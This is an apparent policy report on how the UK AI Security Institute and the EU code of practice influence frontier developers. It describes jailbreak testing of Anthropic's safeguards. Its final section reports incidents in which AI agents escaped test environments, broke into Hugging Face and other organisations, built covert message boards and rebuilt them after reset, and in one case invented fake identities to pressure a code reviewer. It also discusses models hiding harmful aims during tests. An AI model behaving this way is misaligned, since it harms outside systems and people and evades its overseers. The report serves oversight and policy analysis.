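AISI also runs experiments with human participants. In December 2025, *Science* published AISI's large-scale study of how persuasive conversational AI can be. Two months later, AISI reported on a pilot study of how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks, which it ran with the government's Future of Work Unit.

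### Safeguards that developers fixed

Anthropic's September 2025 account is good evidence that government testing changes what a developer does. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from misuse. They found weaknesses both before and after release, and Anthropic described its response to each kind:

- It patched one group of weaknesses in the early classifiers.
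- One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack.
- Two sets of findings on disguised requests led it to improve its detection and filtering.
- Another universal jailbreak, which the testers had developed with an automated system, was still feeding into improvements when Anthropic wrote.

The restructuring is the most convincing item on this list. A company might fix a small flaw to please a government tester, but is unlikely to redesign a central defence unless it thinks the problem is serious.

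Anthropic might eventually have found the problem itself, since it has its own specialists and pays members of the public for finding flaws. But the government testers had much deeper access than most outsiders, including a list of known weaknesses and live scores from the classifiers. They could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding and adjust the next one. They also brought knowledge of national security threats that a company can't easily hire. At the very least, they probably led Anthropic to make the change sooner.

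It is harder to say how much of this was due to AISI. Anthropic credits the two institutes together and doesn't say which found which weakness. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, attributes the improvements at both Anthropic and OpenAI to CAISI's research, carried out in partnership with AISI. The two institutes clearly achieved something together, but no public evidence shows what either would have achieved alone.

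AISI's contribution is clearer at OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that AISI worked with the company between May and August 2025 to test and improve the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, especially those against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. The report links this work to better safeguards only in general terms, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's description of particular changes.

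These accounts are also publicity. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) came out on 12 September, the same day as Anthropic's post, and AISI welcomed both a day later. Everyone involved had a reason to present the work as a success, and Anthropic doesn't mention any finding it decided not to act on.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes fairly modest claims about its own work. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work as a way to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. AISI's website adds that the institute's access lets it support developers' safety decisions, but gives no example of a decision the institute changed.

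A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had used its early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister named no change that Anthropic had made in response.

### Risk ratings and launches

GPT-6.2 Astra is the most recent case in which AISI might have affected a launch. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. Thesis9 reported that OpenAI told the Guardian it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access.

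OpenAI described only the order of events, so this may not have been a response to AISI's results, though it sounds like one. The tests ended just four days before the launch, which is enough time to tighten a filter but probably not to design a vetting scheme. OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, which would have been reason enough for strict safeguards.

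AISI announced in December that its results supported this rating. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal, and Zero Energy tested much the same thing. Independent support for a developer's rating is useful to governments and customers, who would otherwise have to take the company's word for it. AISI's support would also make it harder for OpenAI to lower the rating later. But OpenAI had already chosen the highest level, so the support didn't change the rating.

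| What happened | Who credits AISI | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic patched and restructured its safeguards (2025) | Anthropic, jointly with CAISI | Strong for the two institutes together |
| OpenAI improved safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent (2025) | OpenAI | Moderate, with few details |
| OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards (2026) | Nobody directly | Weak, based on the order of events |
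| OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" (2026) | AISI says its results support the rating | No sign that AISI changed it |
| AISI identified risks in Mythos and Fable before release (2026) | A British minister | No resulting change named |

No developer is publicly known to have delayed a release because of AISI. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but there is no public evidence that AISI found the problem or persuaded OpenAI to take it more seriously. AISI could still have caused short delays. If a developer postponed a launch by three days to fix something AISI had found, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

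### Research grants

AISI also pays for research that developers might use later. Its largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The first round awarded more than £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing resources and advice from AISI's alignment team.

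Some of this money came from backers other than AISI, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several philanthropic funders, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Having developers help pay for independent research is a small success for AISI, although they might have spent the money on alignment anyway. It also means that AISI runs a fund partly financed by companies whose models it tests, which is a mild conflict of interest that would matter more if AISI could punish them.

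An earlier programme offered up to £200,000 per project for research on making society more resilient to AI. AISI announced 20 awards in April 2025, so the programme would have cost at most £4 million.

Grants influence developers slowly, because a researcher may need two or three years to produce a method that works, and a company must then decide to use it. AISI thinks it is unlikely to run another round like the Alignment Project in 2026, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

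### The letter to the prime minister

AISI can also influence developers indirectly by telling ministers what it finds. Its most prominent attempt so far is the four-page letter that its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. The letter went well beyond hacking results to report that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

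They said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Overall, they concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

The same article attributes to the letter the claim that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript of the hearing, those words are Burnham's own, spoken between two passages he read from the letter. The passages were more cautious than his summary of them.

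According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the next day Burnham had the letter published and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Besides independent checks, he called for human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 countries to agree on these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027.

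Burnham also asked AISI to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. He asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with AISI, but a request from the prime minister isn't binding.

The letter probably caused less of this than the timing suggests. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and told MPs that his intervention had come from those conversations as well as from AISI. Officials must have been working on the Cabinet committee and the four principles before the letter arrived on a Sunday. The government's statement also mentioned £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, but ministers had already announced that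 money.

The letter may instead have been part of a plan that AISI had helped shape through earlier briefings. In that case, its main purpose would have been to give Burnham a public, expert basis for what he already intended to say. The letter would still have had influence, because a prime minister can more easily call for international rules when his own scientists have put their concerns in writing. Its effect on developers will depend on whether the G20 agrees on anything that binds them.

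### Does testing constrain developers?

Critics often object that AISI informs people but doesn't constrain anyone. Ministers largely accept this description. When an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments, the AI minister replied that AISI's role was to build evidence and inform government decisions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* argues that AISI needs a basis in law and regulatory powers, because knowing about a danger doesn't make a company deal with it.

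Developers do act on AISI's findings when they couldn't have discovered the same things alone. The clearest example is Anthropic, which restructured its safeguards although no law required it to. A regulator that only read Anthropic's documents might never have found the weakness AISI found.

This reply works well for findings that are easy to act on. If AISI shows Larch, the hypothetical developer, a way around its safeguards that engineers can fix in a week, Larch has good reason to fix it, because misuse of its model would be embarrassing and might bring lawsuits. But if fixing a weakness would delay Larch's launch by four months, Larch would lose four months of sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. It might still wait, but there is no public case of a developer delaying a launch that long because of AISI.

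Capability results are also less useful to a developer than safeguard results. Engineers can repair the weakness that a working jailbreak exposes, but they have nothing specific to fix when a test finds that a model can take over a simulated network, especially if the model's hacking skill comes from the same general ability that makes it good at programming. The developer can restrict who uses the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but both companies can learn from their own tests that such restrictions are needed.

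The safeguards AISI helps improve protect only models that developers run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its protections. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A better safeguard on a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months before a similarly capable model is available without that safeguard.

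OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that AISI and CAISI use different methods, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Some critics argue that tests without common standards can't support a claim that a model is safe. Common standards would make results easier to compare, but a test still couldn't prove that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one.

That problem is worst for the risks in the letter to Burnham. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) distinguishes between people misusing AI and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. It argues that testing for misuse may be manageable, while testing for the second may prove impossible with current methods. A model that can hack will usually do so when testers ask, but a model with harmful aims might behave well throughout the test. AISI's strongest record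 with developers is on misuse, where testers can give engineers a working attack to defend against. It may have no equally convincing evidence to give them about loss of control.

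## What the EU code of practice requires and what it has changed

The AI Act sets out frontier developers' duties in a few short articles, and the code of practice fills in the details. The leading developers were already doing much of what the code requires, so it has changed their conduct less than its length suggests. The clearest change since July 2025 is that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have added harmful manipulation to the risks they say they manage, most likely because of the code. Signatories also promise the AI Office a detailed report on each new frontier model, but outsiders can't read the reports.

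### Who wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission appointed them, and they spent nine months writing drafts and taking comments from developers, civil society groups and other specialists. Nine of them wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), with Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio as chairs. Bengio had advised Britain's taskforce in 2023.

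The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The final version, published on 10 July 2025, has ten. By 1 August, the Commission and the AI Board had confirmed that developers could use the code to show compliance.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for recording the information developers must keep about a model. The copyright chapter covers the policy every developer needs for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk.

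The safety chapter's drafters assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better way to identify frontier models.

### Taking one model through the safety chapter

Suppose the hypothetical developer Larch has signed the code and is preparing to launch a new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text of Larch's commitments.

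Larch first needs a safety framework. For each main risk, the framework must define "tiers", which are measurable levels of capability, and describe the safeguards Larch would need at each. Larch must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Larch must finish the framework at least two weeks before launch, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of approving it, and review it at least once a year.

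Next, Larch identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- helping people to carry out large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

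Larch must also look for other systemic risks, for example to privacy, the environment or democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

It then tests the model. Its evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as likely attackers would, and should normally have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, though not as a fixed minimum. By comparison, AISI spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

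Larch uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a probability or just a word such as "moderate".

The most important step is the acceptance decision. Larch may proceed only if it judges that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of AISI's ten runs on The Last Ones, which was compatible with a true success rate of up to about 65%. If Larch had set its limit at 50% and got the same result, it couldn't safely conclude that its model was below the limit.

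If the risk is too high, Larch has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Larch also has to protect the model's weights from theft, including by about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code lists insiders as another threat, including the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights out of the company. Larch can skip the security measures if anyone can already download a more capable model.

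These rules also apply to developing and using a model, so Larch must run lighter tests at set points during development. Covering development partly fills a gap in the Commission's legal powers, which don't clearly cover a model before it is on the market.

Larch must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed or Larch has looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 working days would count as a proper search. If Larch then gave the evaluators another 20 working days for their tests, the two steps would take eight weeks, which is a long time when flagship models can be released ten weeks apart.

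### The model report and what follows the launch

By launch day, Larch must send the AI Office a model report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must explain why Larch considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, any available reports from outside evaluators, and Larch's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

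It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is useful because a score of zero on a hacking test could mean that the model can't hack or that a bug stopped it from typing commands, and a reader can often tell which from a few samples.

If the AI Office thinks Larch is acting in good faith, it can let Larch deliver the full report up to 15 working days late, as long as Larch sends a shorter one right away. The AI Office could therefore get most of the evidence three weeks after customers get the model. It has no veto in either case, so if it disagreed with Larch's judgement, it would have to use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93.

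After launch, Larch must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't punish them for publishing what they find, and can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. It has to update the model report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. For its most capable models, it has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

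Larch must also report serious incidents, with the following deadlines for a first report:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

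The time limit runs from when Larch learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, Larch must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Finally, the code covers responsibility within the company. One executive should monitor how Larch manages risk and can't also run research or product development. This has turned out to be one of the less clear parts of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, analyses how to interpret it and adds a detailed checklist for companies.

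### What a signature buys

The code is voluntary because it is only one way to meet the compulsory duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. A developer that abandoned the code would still have to meet those duties.

Signing the code mainly gives a developer predictability. The European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the code, so Larch can work from a detailed text instead of guessing how a regulator will interpret a phrase like "state of the art". The Commission also promised not to treat a signatory as having broken its commitments just because it hadn't implemented everything immediately after signing. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

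Companies that sign the code can withdraw at any time, and breaking it isn't in itself grounds for a fine. The Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act, although breaking the code would be useful evidence.

A developer that doesn't sign the code has to tell the AI Office what it does instead and explain why that is enough. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the developer's own measures with those in the code. The developer can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

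### Who signed and who refused

The first list, from August 2025, named 26 companies that had signed the whole code, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The European Commission listed 28 by April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight names had disappeared and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The eight were lesser-known names such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and none was a frontier developer. Some of them may never have built a general-purpose model, but the list gives no reason for the removals.

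| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere and 13 others: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta objected that the code would hold back innovation and accused Europe of taking "the wrong path" on AI. It also cited legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025). xAI accepted the most demanding chapter but turned down the two lighter ones. It said it supported AI safety but criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed.

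No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro model AISI tested in the summer of 2026, still wasn't on the list in September. Google signed but expressed concern about the effect of EU rules on innovation. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

In May 2026, Christoph suggested that the AI Office could put pressure on Meta by visibly treating signatories more lightly. Meta's absence from the September list is weak evidence of whether this would work, because the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only a few weeks by then.

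### Did developers' safety frameworks change?

Developers had safety frameworks well before the code, so the code is not the reason these frameworks exist. The research group METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments they would publish such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such frameworks.

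Developers also had some influence on the code. When Anthropic explained why it would sign, it wrote that the frameworks the code requires build on Anthropic's own policy.

It makes more sense to look for something the code requires and the other likely causes don't. Harmful manipulation is the best candidate. The Seoul commitments let companies choose which risks to cover. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation.

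By July 2026, Anthropic was describing the same framework as also covering harmful manipulation. It gave no reason, but the code is a better explanation than a change in Anthropic's own view of the risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it considers best practice whether or not a law requires it, still had no threshold for manipulation. Anthropic would naturally have added one there if it had come to see manipulation as a catastrophic risk. However, the December announcement was about California, so Anthropic may have left out a risk that the framework already covered for the EU.

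Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in version 3 on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Commission published the code and more than three months before SB 53 took effect.

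The timing fits the code well, but Google DeepMind attributed the change to its work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. A footnote in its *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to British government guidance, METR, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. The company also does its own research on manipulation, so it might have added that risk without the code, though perhaps later.

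The strongest evidence of the code's influence comes from OpenAI. On 28 May 2026, nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the same four risks as the code. Some of the definitions are nearly identical. For cyberattacks, both documents list "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling" as examples. OpenAI states that its document is the public summary of the framework the code requires.

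The same document is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53, and parts of it follow that Californian law rather than the code. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that match California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Companies have good reason to write one document for both laws, and METR (2025) published a sample framework that labels which passages come from the code and which from SB 53.

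### New words or new practices?

A company can add a risk to a document without managing it. Google DeepMind has done some real work on manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new manipulation tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described a study that measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to an AI told to steer them, an AI not told to do so, or no AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. But in March 2026 it still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

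OpenAI has published less. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no tiers for the risk. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This may be right for influence campaigns, which are easier to spot in how people use a model than in laboratory tests. But the code requires measurable tiers and evaluations for all four compulsory risks, so OpenAI's published framework appears to fall short.

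There are other places where OpenAI's wording is softer than the code's:

- Signatories must use outside evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek outside input.
- Signatories can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. OpenAI will skip it if the capabilities haven't "materially" changed, and doesn't mention the other two.
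- Signatories must always have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's highest cyber tier, Tier 3, uses much the same test as the "Critical" rating it gave GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, it has none left.

The last point matters because a developer defines tiers in advance to know when to stop and think. Once a model is in the top tier, the framework no longer specifies what change would call for stronger safeguards.

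The public document is only a summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office a stricter version. The AI Office still has an obvious reason to ask about the gaps.

Two 2025 studies could serve as a baseline for measuring progress. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' practices with the code's measures, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an evaluation of companies' frameworks by the research group SaferAI. Both studies predate OpenAI's new framework and the start of enforcement, so neither can show whether enforcement improved compliance.

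### Weighing the rival causes

| Change since July 2025 | Most likely cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers added harmful manipulation | The code | Google DeepMind's own research |
| Anthropic published a compliance framework | SB 53 | The code |
| OpenAI published a compliance framework | The code and SB 53 together | None obvious |
| The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk in the EU | The code | General preparation for EU law |
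| Signatories promise the AI Office unredacted frameworks and model reports | The code | The Act's own duties |

The Irish board is a clear result of EU rules, but perhaps not an important one. OpenAI develops its models in the United States, and the directors of a subsidiary seem unlikely to block a launch that head office wants. They could block it only in Europe, and there is no public case of them trying.

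The model reports could matter more. Frontier developers had long published system cards, and OpenAI emphasised in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had tested its models and published such cards for years. But a company can leave an embarrassing result out of a system card, whereas the code requires model reports to include all relevant results, along with random samples and plans for the next six months. How much the AI Office learns depends on how candid the reports are, and neither the Office nor the developers have published one in full.

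The code may also keep existing practices in place, like the 34 pages that Larch might have taken off its website. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures that voluntary commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The same argument applies to the code, though less strongly, because a company can withdraw its signature. For example, by July 2026 Anthropic's voluntary policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, while its compliance framework covered them. Anthropic could drop a risk from the voluntary policy at any time, but it would have to explain to regulators why it dropped one from the compliance framework.

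No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a launch because of the code. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as the code would require if the risk was unacceptable, but OpenAI's own process for such decisions dates from 2023.

### Did industry weaken the drafts?

Critics of the code have argued that pressure from industry weakened it. The number of commitments fell from 16 in March 2025 to ten in July. The third draft had also left out key performance indicators, which would have made compliance easier to check. The drafters said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

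The number of commitments is a poor measure of strictness, because drafters can merge two commitments without removing anything. A better measure is the exceptions, which let developers go without outside evaluators if they can't find any, send the full report late, and describe a risk in a single word. The texts don't show who asked for these exceptions. Some are reasonable, since there may be too few qualified evaluators, for example.

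Developers had bargaining power because a voluntary code that no large developer signed would have failed. OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign only if the AI Board approved the existing version, so any government that wanted a stricter text at that stage risked losing OpenAI's signature. But the drafters didn't give developers everything they wanted, since Meta rejected the whole code and xAI turned down two of its three chapters.

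The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but still called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. That may well be true, but few comparable frameworks existed in July 2025, and SB 53 wasn't yet in force.

### Secret reports and self-assessment

Another complaint is that the public sees too little. Model reports go to the AI Office, and a signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The signatory is the first to judge whether a summary is necessary, and it can remove anything from it that is commercially sensitive or would weaken its safeguards.

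Some secrecy is justified, because a full report may describe which attacks get past a model's safeguards, and developers would probably write less frankly for the public than for a regulator. The code also gives outside evaluators the right to publish their own findings, which helps. But the summaries could easily be longer. SB 53 may do more than the code to inform the public, because it makes developers publish their frameworks, while the code mainly has them report to the AI Office.

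The most serious criticism is that developers judge their own risk. Larch chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides what is acceptable. Another company could test an equally capable model, set a stricter limit and reach the opposite conclusion, and both would have followed the code. The code also repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which gave companies so much discretion at Bletchley, but it at least defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office can use that definition to argue against a company's decision.

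Some self-assessment is unavoidable, because nobody knows a model as well as the company that built it. The drafters therefore made developers justify their decisions in writing to a regulator that can check them. Because checking takes staff, they published a statement with the code calling for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal what a company had left out of its report.

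The Commission has done the cheaper of these two things. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool. The office's safety unit still had about 40 people at most in the summer of 2026.

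## Incidents and enforcement since summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people or computer systems outside the test. (An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself.) The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By early December the Commission had announced no proceedings or fines against any model provider, but four months is too short to conclude that its powers are weak. A more serious problem is that developers may not have to report incidents involving unreleased models.

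### The incidents

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and carried out the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

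OpenAI had known for some time that its agents were getting around their limits. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. Several copies of a model had been sharing results on an improvised message board, which OpenAI discovered only after about two months, when heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI reset the board and closed the gaps, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The break-in at Hugging Face followed, with the models looking for the answers to a test.

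At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In its September assessment, Anthropic counts four incidents, which it disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Meta had a similar case.

AISI's incident began on 25 July, during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned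 off the developers' cyber filters, so they had not escaped from containment.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent: some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online.

Two more OpenAI cases became public in September. On the 5th, the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On the 11th, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws (Euractiv, *OpenAI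 n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

### Who told whom

| Incident | When the developer knew | How the Commission learned | How the British government learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | By 21 July | From OpenAI, before OpenAI went public | No private notice known |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | By 30 July | From Anthropic, before Anthropic went public | No private notice known |
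| AISI's own test | By early August, probably from AISI | Not known | From AISI, which detected it on 28 July |
| OpenAI agents on the Graz wiki | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | Sources conflict | Not known |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | Not known | Knew by 18 September, without a formal report | Not known |

The entries on Hugging Face and Anthropic rely on statements by one Commission official, who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes the official but gives no dates for the notices.

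*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports, however, that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI told only the Commission, and only shortly before publishing, since members of parliament would then have learned of the case from the blog post.

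Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, and he has a point even if the official is right. The Commission learned of the break-in when OpenAI chose to tell it. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but nearly everything else known about it came from OpenAI, as the trade association DIGITAL SME observed.

Britain relies on developers to volunteer such information. In March, before any of the incidents became public, an MP asked Narayan, the AI minister, how AISI learns systematically about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure.

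### Must a developer report a model that is still in testing?

Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside Article 55's duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market.

But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. It was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI was required to report incidents involving it to the AI Office. The exclusion for testing before release wouldn't help OpenAI much, even if it was only testing Sol at the time, because Sol had been released.

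Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. This seems right. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Küsters's argument would be much harder to answer.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, tests an unreleased model in March and the model breaks into a hospital supplier's network. Larch releases the model in May. On Küsters's reading, Larch needn't tell the AI Office anything in March. If Larch has signed the code of practice, it would struggle to justify omitting the break-in from the model report due by launch day. The AI Office would then learn of the break-in two months after it happened. If Larch cancelled the launch, the AI Office might never learn of it.

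If OpenAI first suspected its own models on 16 July, when Hugging Face made the incident public, the code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches was 21 July. By the Commission official's account, OpenAI would have met that deadline if its private notice counted as a report. If OpenAI suspected its models earlier, the deadline was earlier too.

It's also unclear how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the worst of its known incidents, but not the RubyGems incident, and Euractiv inferred that the company reads the duty narrowly. Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported the Graz wiki incident. Cornelißen, citing Reuters, writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about it, while Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI hadn't. One of them may have confused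 it with the Hugging Face report. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when OpenAI's report had arrived.

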